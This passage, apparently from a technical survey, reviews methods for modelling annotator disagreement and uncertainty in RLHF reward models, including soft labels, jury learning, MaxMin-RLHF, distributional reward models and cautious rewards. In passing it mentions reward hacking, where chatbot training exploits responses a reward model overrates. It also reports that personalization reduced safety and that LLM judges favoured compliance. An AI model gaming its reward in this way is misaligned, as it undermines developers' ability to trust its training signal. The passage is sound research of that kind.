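A simpler variant needs no change to the loss. In each pass through the data, the developer draws one annotator's vote at random for each item and trains on it as if it were the only label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that this has the same expected loss as soft labels. On photographs with about fifty votes each, both methods had a test loss of about 0.51, against 0.73 for majority labels. With five votes each, sampled votes did slightly better than soft labels, with a test loss of 0.56 against 0.59. Sampling could therefore be useful for preference datasets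 with three or four votes per item, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo found that soft labels did not help on contested posts. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority labels and another on soft labels. A third had a separate output layer, or head, for each of 106 annotators, and they averaged the heads' predictions.

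| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy when they split between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on those splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Soft labels gained one percentage point on the hateful–offensive splits, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.284). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods cannot repair the damage and that developers should change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graded scale of harm.

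The conclusion is too strong, because accuracy here means matching the majority's label. If two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, a classifier that has learned the split perfectly will still rank "hateful" first, as will one trained on the majority vote. Soft labels should mainly affect confidence, and the classifier trained on them was less confident when it was wrong. Averaging the separate heads also merged the annotators' views again, which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

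### Separate heads for clusters

Training a separate head for each annotator works badly when many annotators have labelled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one head per group. This requires annotator IDs and enough overlap in the items they labelled to compare annotators, but no demographic information.

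They tested the idea on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. For hate speech, the average macro-F1 was 73.9 with separate heads in a shared network and 61.2 with majority labels. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and counts every label equally. For emotion, the averages were 49.2 and 45.1. Majority labels gave the best result on only three datasets.

Some of these gains come from comparison with a baseline that failed to learn. On the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, the majority-label baseline scored 26.5, exactly what a program would score by always answering "neutral", the label of 66% of the posts. The Nigerian Pidgin baseline also scored the same as a program that always gives the most common label. Belay and colleagues also graded every method against the majority's labels, so their results don't show whether the heads represent minority views.

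### Juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with seats divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws many juries of that composition from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

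In a test, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as a default jury of the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

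The method needs annotator identities, recorded traits and many labels per person. It models individuals, so it doesn't assume that all women or all Black annotators agree. The developer still has to know which traits matter. If annotators split along lines that the recorded traits don't capture, allocating jury seats by trait won't reliably represent each side. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to reward models. It learns a few basic reward functions, describes each annotator by the weights they give these functions, and builds an adjustable jury from the resulting personal rewards.

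### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Their method has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Train the language model in small steps. Before each step, find the group with the lowest expected reward, and use that group's reward model for the update.

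Fitting a separate reward model to each group of annotators requires annotator identities, several choices from each person and a decision about the number of groups. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate people with different tastes. A single pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the majority was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large, compared with 50% for random guessing.

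They then compared trained chatbots with the original language model. In one pair of groups, the minority's win rate was 60% with MaxMin training, 45% with pooled training at a ten-to-one ratio of majority to minority, and 52% with pooled training on equal groups. In the other two pairs, pooled training on equal groups came within 3 points of MaxMin. GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Giving the groups equal weight in ordinary training may achieve much of the benefit.

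Annotators' choices also can't show which group is worst off, because they depend only on the difference in reward between responses. In the earlier example, 60% would gain 0.1 from A and 40% would gain 1 from B. If each group's reward for its less preferred response is 0, the groups are equally well off when the chatbot gives A 91% of the time. If each group's reward for its favorite is 0 instead, they are equally well off when it gives A 9% of the time. Both scales fit the data equally well, so how often the chatbot gives A depends on which one the developer chooses.

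The rule works best when a compromise exists. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the chatbot learned to write short, positive reviews. When the groups want incompatible things and have equal stakes, the outcome is a coin toss, even if one group has 99% of the people. Chua and colleagues add that a method can take diversity into account and still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

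### Rewards in proportion to preferences

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer A should equal the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model with weight 0.6 that prefers A and a model with weight 0.4 that prefers B match the split exactly. A single model that always prefers A is off by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16.

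The method builds the set by training one reward model on the vote shares, training the next on the error that remains, adjusting all the weights, and repeating. On four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, sets of only two to four models often had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and improvement levelled off at around six. However, a single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict a 60% chance for A. The test doesn't count this because it uses only which response each reward model ranks higher. The benefit of having several models is that each can be used to train a chatbot with a consistent outlook.

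The method needs several votes per pair but no annotator identities. This is its main attraction but also its main weakness, because vote shares don't show which preferences the same people hold. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 60% prefer a formal tone. The overlap could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of people without changing the vote shares. A reward model in the set can therefore combine preferences that few or no people hold together. Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover the true groups and aim only to match the vote shares.

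They also prove that a developer can remove reward models whose judgments differ unusually often from the population's, with a limited loss of accuracy. This protects users from extreme outlooks, but it can also exclude a small minority whose tastes are unusual but harmless.

### Personalization and asking the user

Personalization gives each user their own reward. Training a separate model for each user would take too much data, so developers usually assume that people differ along a few underlying dimensions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that use a handful of choices to estimate a user's position on these dimensions, or the weights they give to a shared set of rewards.

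Results for personalization are mixed so far. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. It also found that personalization could make a model up to 20% less aligned with safety standards. In the PRISM follow-up, personalization was barely better than training on everyone's ratings.

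Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. On its questions about art and entertainment, three general-purpose models from one family scored 48.5% (1.8 billion parameters), 66.0% (7 billion) and 63.2% (20 billion).

Simulated labels make data cheaper to collect, but AI simulators imitate some people much better than others, as Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* They propose asking humans a limited number of questions, chosen to add the most to a measure of social welfare. This can give priority to people whose labels are currently of poor quality. The developer has to choose the measure and the priorities.

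Asking the user requires no past data. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims for a chatbot that serves people with different views: presenting a range of reasonable answers, adopting a perspective on request, and matching the distribution of answers in a population. A setting for "brief" or "detailed" answers is a simple way to let users choose a perspective. There seems to be no published comparison between asking users for their preferences and inferring them from data. Asking should work well when people know what they want and the same preference applies to many prompts, but a question before every answer would be a nuisance.

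### Matching the rule to the pattern

**Averaging suits disagreement that comes from error.** Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from that average are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every response. Carelessness and changing moods may come close to meeting this condition. It fails if people disagree much more about some responses than others, or if the same people always deviate in the same direction. Anyone who averages labels is judging that the deviations are mistakes or moods that the chatbot need not respond to.

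**A median suits a range of opinion around a single peak.** Suppose five people want answers of 50, 80, 100, 150 and 600 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Three of the five prefer 100 words to any longer answer, and three prefer it to any shorter one, so the median of 100 beats any other length in a majority vote. If the person who wants 600 words asks for 1,000 to sway the result, the mean rises from 196 to 276, but the median stays at 100.

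The median gives equal weight to someone who is slightly dissatisfied and someone who finds the answer useless, which is also a value judgment. Using it requires knowing what length each person wants. Ratings of one answer don't reveal this, so a developer would need to ask people for their ideal length or have them rate several versions. For numerical targets, training with absolute instead of squared error makes a model learn the median. Nobody seems to have tested a median rule on preference labels, and jury learning takes the median over juries, not over people.

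Neither the mean nor the median works when annotators split into two opposing groups. If five people want 50 words and five want 600, the mean is 325, which suits no one. Every length from 50 to 600 is a median, and if one person switches groups, the median jumps to the length that the larger group wants.

**When annotators fall into camps, a developer can train several reward models or ask the user what they prefer.** Before building separate models, the developer should check that they predict annotators' choices on new items better than one pooled model does, and that the improvement is larger than the one found with shuffled labels. Using separate models assumes that each camp is entitled to what it wants, which is easy to accept for length or tone but much harder for insults or medical advice.

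Before applying any rule to a small dissenting minority, we need to know why it disagrees. In the earlier example of coded hate speech, the few annotators who objected had understood something the others missed. A jury with seats reserved for the targeted group can use this knowledge, whereas a median would discard it. If the minority only prefers a different tone, reserved seats would impose its taste on everyone else, and a tone setting would serve it better.

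### Majority rule and its critics

If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, majority rule has several advantages. In the 60–40 example, it satisfies more people than the alternative, gives everyone an equal vote, and doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Rules that give extra weight to strong preferences reward exaggeration, and maximin can give a tiny group as much influence as everyone else combined.

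Gordon and colleagues object to using majority rule without examining it. They note that political systems limit majorities, for example with a second legislative chamber, because strict majority rule tends to exclude minorities. In machine learning, the choice to use majority rule is often hidden in a routine data-processing step, and developers may not know which annotators are being overruled. The objection is most serious when a fixed camp of, say, 40% loses every vote, since annotators who waver will win some. A chatbot also has less need for majority rule than a legislature does, because it can often give different people different answers.

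### The case for one shared standard

For some questions, giving people different answers would be wrong. If 40% of annotators believe a false claim about a vaccine, a chatbot should not repeat it to 40% of users or offer it as a setting. The same applies to safety, because an unsafe answer may harm someone other than the user. A user's wish for instructions to make a poison should not count. The increase in unsafe behaviour that Dong and colleagues found is a good reason to personalize only within fixed limits.

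Averaging safety with other preferences is also risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on attempts to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 4% of cases, and one trained on both kinds of labels did so in 25%. Making safety a separate requirement avoids trading it against helpfulness.

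Someone still has to set a shared standard. Raters in the DICES datasets disagreed about what was unsafe, and HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about where offence becomes hatred. On posts that split annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs who gave different labels agreed on at least half of the words that either person had highlighted as evidence. These pairs were probably applying different thresholds to the same words. Halpern and colleagues recommend a neutral answer or a refusal on some highly contested issues, but note that a seemingly neutral answer can hide a bias and that too many refusals make a chatbot less useful.

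The reply is right about how to set the standard, but it doesn't follow that each person should have a separate standard. On factual questions, the standard should come from evidence and qualified reviewers, since a majority of annotators can be wrong. On safety questions, the standard can give weight to the people at risk without letting each user choose the limit.

A shared safety standard also need not follow the majority. Suppose a developer judges a harmful answer to be nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and treats the share of annotators who object as the probability of harm. The chatbot should then refuse if more than 10% object. Among the 104 raters in DICES-350 who passed the quality checks, eleven objections would be enough. A few careless raters can decide the outcome when the threshold is this low, so checking individual annotators matters more than under majority rule.

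## Reporting disagreement and uncertainty in a reward model

A rule such as "refuse if more than 10% object" depends on the share of people who would object to a response. Chatbots constantly produce responses that no annotator has seen, so a reward model has to predict that share. A single score can't express it. A score of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone finds the response mediocre, that half of people love it and half hate it, or that the response is so unlike the training data that the score is a guess.

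### Two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement uncertainty is the spread in reward that comes from real differences between people. More data does not remove it. If 30% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, a million labels will only make the estimate of that share more precise. Model uncertainty is doubt about the reward that comes from limited data or unfamiliar inputs, and more labels can reduce it. Researchers usually call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, though "aleatoric" also covers careless clicks and changes of mood.

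One way to separate disagreement from uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. For example, five models could each predict the share of people who would prefer response A.

| Case | Five predictions | Entropy of the average | Disagreement part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but contested | 68%, 69%, 70%, 71%, 72% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 | 0.00 |
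| Unfamiliar | 99%, 99%, 99%, 50%, 3% | 0.88 bits | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The average prediction is 70% in both cases, so the total entropy is the same. The disagreement part is the average of the five models' entropies, and the model part is the rest of the total. For ratings, the total variance splits the same way, into the average variance of the models' predicted distributions and the variance of those distributions' means.

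In practice the two estimates overlap. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this on photographs of facial expressions and reports correlations with human disagreement of 0.657 for the disagreement estimate and 0.586 for the model estimate. According to the paper, a single number can recover much of the disagreement but can't separate an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar kind of image.

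Estimating disagreement well also takes repeated labels. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation for the disagreement estimate was 0.785 when training included annotator disagreement and 0.523 when it did not. A developer who can't afford several labels for every item should still collect them for some.

### Estimating model uncertainty

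*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, which measure the spread of scores from several output layers, or several sets of small adjustments, trained on one language model. The third, dropout, switches off random parts of the network on each pass. The fourth treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and calculates how far the score could move, given the training data.

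The standard deviation of scores across an ensemble of reward models can overstate uncertainty. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero point, so five models can agree on every comparison and still give scores centered on different values, which makes the standard deviation large. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each model's rewards centered near zero.

Each method gives a range for the reward, which translates into a range for the preference. Suppose A's reward is 1.0 ± 0.3 and B's is 0.2 ± 0.3. The gap is 0.8 but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4, so the predicted share of people who prefer A is 69%, with bounds of 55% and 80%. *RewardUQ* counts this prediction as confident because the two reward ranges don't overlap. Confidence here means only that more people probably prefer A than B, and the predicted share who prefer B is still 31%.

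Bounds on the preference rate should contain the true rate, but bounds of 0% and 100% always do, so a good method must also make confident predictions often and rarely make ones that are wrong. The last-layer method did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one of the three training datasets. Starting from a language model already tuned for reward modeling mattered more for the methods that keep the underlying model fixed. The comparison did not include training a chatbot with any of these estimates.

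### Why a variance is not enough

Many reward models express disagreement as a mean and a variance, which together define a normal curve. Suppose half of annotators rate a response 1 on a 1-to-5 scale and the other half rate it 5. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4. A normal curve with those values puts about 20% of ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, where there are none, and another 32% below 1 or above 5, outside the scale.

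A model that predicted the mean and variance perfectly would also give almost the same curve for the broad range and the two opposed camps in the first table of rating patterns. Their means are 3.0 and 3.2, and their variances are 2.00 and 2.16. A model that predicts the share of annotators at each rating would distinguish them.

### Single scores on contested pairs

In theory, a single-score model can represent disagreement about a pair by giving the two responses similar rewards. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and ran them on new pairs. The table gives the average predicted chance that the response with the higher reward wins. "Agreed" pairs are those where no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

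| Training labels | MultiPref, agreed | MultiPref, contested | HelpSteer2, agreed | HelpSteer2, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| All individual labels | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.678 |

The models were nearly as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence on both kinds of pair. Pooled labels give a model the right odds for the pairs it trains on. To estimate the odds correctly for a new pair, it also has to predict disagreement from the text, and these models had not learned to do that.

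Language models used as judges also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%. Picking a winner in contested cases can penalize chatbots for reasonable policies. When annotators were divided over whether a model should have answered, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to requests for clarification.

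### Predicting a distribution

Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of distributional reward model, which output a distribution of scores for each response. The first predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². The difference between an annotator's rewards for A and B then follows a normal curve with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators giving similar rewards to similar responses, and during training it depends on the share of ties. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the annotators' labels.

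Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 in A's favor. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 48% of people rate A and B as tied and 48% slightly prefer A. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B.

The second model predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5, so it can represent a distribution with two peaks. It needs individual ratings, which only HelpSteer2 has. Zhang and colleagues score how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted shares for 1 and 5. An even split between those ratings gets the maximum score of 0.25, but an even split between 2 and 4 gets 0. Applying the Esteban–Ray index to the predicted shares would detect both splits.

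The table shows accuracy in predicting annotators' choices and the AUROC for detecting contested pairs, those with strong preferences on both sides. AUROC is the chance that a random contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, a smaller gap between the two rewards counts as more disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
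|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Squared error, all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating distribution | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement. The mean-and-variance model did better without losing accuracy, and the rating-distribution model did better still on HelpSteer2 but lost about two points of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 is useful for deciding what to review first, but it is too low to judge any single item, since the model would rank a contested pair below an uncontested one about a third of the time.

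Zhang and colleagues used the rating-distribution model in this way to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. They read the 50 prompts with the highest divisiveness scores. On 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favored the responses that complied every time.

### What choices cannot identify

A mean-and-variance model trained only on plain choices has a deeper problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that such choices can't determine the variance. If each response's reward follows an independent normal curve with mean r and standard deviation s, then

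P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. With means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, A wins 76% of the time. With means of 20 and 10 and standard deviations of 10, A also wins 76% of the time. No number of choices can show which description is right.

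The multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A model might then predict twice as much spread for one prompt as for another with no support in the data. Zhang and colleagues' model largely avoids this problem because its fixed cutoffs for slight and strong preferences set a scale.

Fang and colleagues' repair uses two anchors, which are fixed levels of quality τ₁ and τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "good". (These are unrelated to the penalty τ used in training.) For each response, let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who place it at or above each level, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve with those shares below them. Then

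s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the anchors are at 2 and 4. If 84% of people place a response at 2 or higher and 16% at 4 or higher, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2.

The proof assumes that opinions follow a normal curve, and the formula fails badly when they don't. If half of people rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the same 50% are above both anchors, so the formula divides by zero. If the shares above the two anchors are instead 52% and 48%, it gives a standard deviation of about 20 on a five-point scale. A third anchor would let the developer check whether opinions fit a normal curve.

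The experiments also depart from the theory by taking anchor labels from another reward model or from language-model judges, which score each response without showing how people's opinions of it vary. These labels also gave the trained model extra information about quality. On the benchmark RewardBench, a model trained on MultiPref with anchor labels from one judge reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the same design without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model reached 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. Fang and colleagues show in simulations that anchors recover the true variance, but in their tests on real data they don't compare the predicted variance with annotators' disagreement. Asking people the two anchor questions would be a better test of the method.

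### A distribution of any shape

The diffusion reward model that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 predicts a distribution of ratings without assuming its shape. It uses the same method as image generators that turn random noise into a picture in small steps. During training, the developer adds noise to a real rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a language model's summary of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes it over ten steps to produce a rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of ratings that serves as the predicted distribution, and their average can be used as an ordinary reward.

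Wang and colleagues trained the main version on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and a second version on 273,000 pairwise choices. Pairwise choices have no ratings to add noise to, so they gave the winner and the loser artificial rewards one point apart. The scale of the second version's distributions therefore comes from the developers' choice of gap, as Fang and colleagues' proof would lead us to expect.

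Wang and colleagues compared the main version's predictions with HelpSteer2's individual ratings. One baseline always predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings, regardless of the response. Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the share of each rating separately, regardless of how far apart the ratings are. Lower is better for all three.

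| Quality and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was closer to the annotators on all three measures for helpfulness, but for correctness it was better on Wasserstein distance and worse on the other two. An average error of 0.8 points is large on a 0-to-4 scale, although part of it is unavoidable when the human distribution consists of three to five ratings.

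The model's predictions for helpfulness split into separate clusters more often when annotators disagreed more. They split for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But a split prediction is only a weak sign of disagreement. These rates imply that ratings are at least two points apart on 53% of responses with split predictions, compared with 43% of all responses. Some of the remaining responses with split predictions may be divisive but happened to get similar ratings from the few annotators who rated them.

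Used as an ordinary scorer, the model averaged 66.2 across a set of reward benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. The best single-score model in the comparison, trained on far more data, averaged 76.9. On one benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of drawing more samples, but averaging mainly removes noise that the sampling introduced, and the single-score model trained on the same data got 66.5% in one pass.

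#### Abstaining and cautious ranking

The predicted distributions can also show when to leave a decision to someone else. For a pair of responses, Wang and colleagues calculate p, the share of sampled ratings in which the first response beats the second. Uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when p is one half. On the helpfulness pairs of the RMB benchmark, dropping the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. The dropped pairs had an error rate of about 36% and contained more than half of all errors. On five tasks with checkable answers, the average gain was 2.8 points.

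These gains would help a developer who can send hard cases to people. They don't show that a whole distribution is necessary, because a single-score model could also abstain when two rewards are close, and Wang and colleagues did not test that.

When the system has to choose every time, it ranks responses by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This beat ranking by the mean in every setting, but by only 0.38 points at most. With 32 candidates on the checkable tasks, the gain was 0.16 points, or about four of the benchmark's 2,555 prompts. There are no confidence intervals for the gains.

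### Testing predicted disagreement

A model can match annotators' label distributions more closely on average without learning which items they disagree on. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) shows this with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator.

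They used three kinds of score. The first is the distance between the predicted and actual label distributions, which for yes-or-no labels is twice the gap between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" labels. The second is F1 for detecting contested comments, which combines the share of flagged comments that are contested with the share of contested comments that are flagged. The third is AUROC.

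Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. Only three of the 16 F1 scores beat flagging every comment as contested, and all three came from models that flagged too many. One flagged 56% of Egyptian comments when 25% were contested. The best AUROC was 0.672, while a simple word-frequency model reached about 0.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.537 and 0.620 when asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist.

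The labels limit how high these scores can go. With only three annotators, some comments that divide the population will get unanimous labels, and some that hardly divide it will get split labels. Even a perfect predictor of the population's opinion would therefore score imperfectly. More annotators per test item would show how much of the failure is due to the models. A developer should publish the distance separately for contested and unanimous items, with an AUROC and a simple baseline for each score.

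Knowing which items are contested helps a developer judge how far to trust a prediction. GPT-5.6 Terra and the models trained on majority labels disagreed with the majority on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. On contested comments, some of the predictions counted as errors match the label of an outvoted annotator.

### Using uncertainty in decisions

Lowering a reward for uncertainty makes sense when the uncertainty is the model's own. Training a chatbot to maximize a reward tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, and disagreement within an ensemble can reveal some of them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from the assumption that an adversary may shift the predicted distribution toward low scores, at a cost:

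cautious reward = −τ log E[e^(−r/τ)].

The formula uses the same τ as the Kullback–Leibler penalty, for simplicity. When τ is large, the formula gives the ensemble's average score, and as τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals their mean minus their variance divided by 2τ.

That shortcut can be inaccurate when the ensemble is divided. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1, two score it 0, and τ is 0.1. The mean is 0.8 and the full formula gives 0.16, but the shortcut gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because small ensembles give poor estimates of the distribution's finer features. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

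Some methods also lower the reward when people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread of an ensemble's predictions and the spread of annotators' ratings separately, then discounts the reward for both. It assumes that either kind of spread limits how wrong the reward can be. That is plausible for the ensemble's spread, but a reward model can have no error even when the population it models is divided.

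A penalty on human disagreement can lower a response's score because a minority likes it. Suppose everyone rates response A 3, while 90% rate response B 3 and 10% rate it 5. Nobody likes B less than A, and some people like it much more. B's mean is 3.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so the bound that Wang and colleagues use scores it 3.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.96, below A's 3.00. B scores below A whenever fewer than about 14% of people prefer B and the rest are indifferent, however much the minority likes it.

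The same penalty can protect a minority that dislikes a response. If 90% of annotators rate a response 4 and 10% rate it 1, the penalty lowers its score from 3.7 to 3.34, so it loses to a response that everyone rates 3.5. Using the lowest ratings directly, such as the average among the least satisfied 10%, is a better way to protect the minority because it penalizes 1s without also penalizing 5s. Hahami and colleagues' full formula also never lowers a score because someone's rating rises. Both rules are sensitive to careless low ratings, so they suit safety judgments by annotators whose work is carefully checked better than they suit matters of taste.

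Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that makes smaller training updates when annotators disagree widely. This avoids pushing the chatbot hard toward one side, but they caution that single-reward methods can still oversimplify people's differences.

The two uncertainties therefore call for different actions.

| Disagreement uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
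| Low | Low | Use the average reward |
| Low | High | Lower the reward, abstain or collect labels |
| High | Low | Leave the reward alone and ask the user, or offer both kinds of answer |
| High | High | Collect labels before treating the item as contested |

### A worked report for one item

The final example returns to the necklace question, with invented data from a larger sample of 40 annotators. Each annotator compares the 356-word answer with the 53-word one and also judges 20 other pairs of long and short answers. Half of the annotators judge the necklace pair again two weeks later.

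| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 40 annotators, 20 of them with a repeat label |
| Label distribution | Long: 18 strongly, 7 slightly. Tie: 2. Short: 3 slightly, 10 strongly |
| Share preferring the long answer | 62.5%, 95% interval 47% to 76% |
| Polarization (Esteban–Ray, α = 1, maximum 1) | 0.52, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.67 |
| Repeat labels | 18 of 20 people chose the same side again |
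| Camps, found from the other 20 pairs | 26 people usually prefer long answers and 14 short ones |
| Fit of the camps to this item | Camp membership predicts 33 of 38 choices |
| Acceptability | 10 of the 13 who prefer the short answer would accept the long one |
| Model uncertainty | Five reward models trained without these labels predict 58% to 69% for the long answer |

The polarization score and its whole interval are above 0.32, the score that an even spread over the five labels would give. The camps help explain the split, since guessing "long" for everyone would predict only 25 of the 38 choices. Two people who each chose a side disagree 46% of the time, while people disagree with themselves 10% of the time, so most of the division is lasting. The five reward models give similar predictions, so there is little reason to lower either answer's reward for model uncertainty. The long answer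 is a reasonable default because most people who prefer the short one would accept it, though a length setting would serve them better.

Most of this report would be impossible with only four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref. If three strongly preferred the long answer and one strongly preferred the short one, that one label would put the Esteban–Ray index at 0.75, higher than for the forty people above. For such a pair, the developer should leave out the polarization score and publish the four labels and the reward model's predicted distribution, marked as a prediction.
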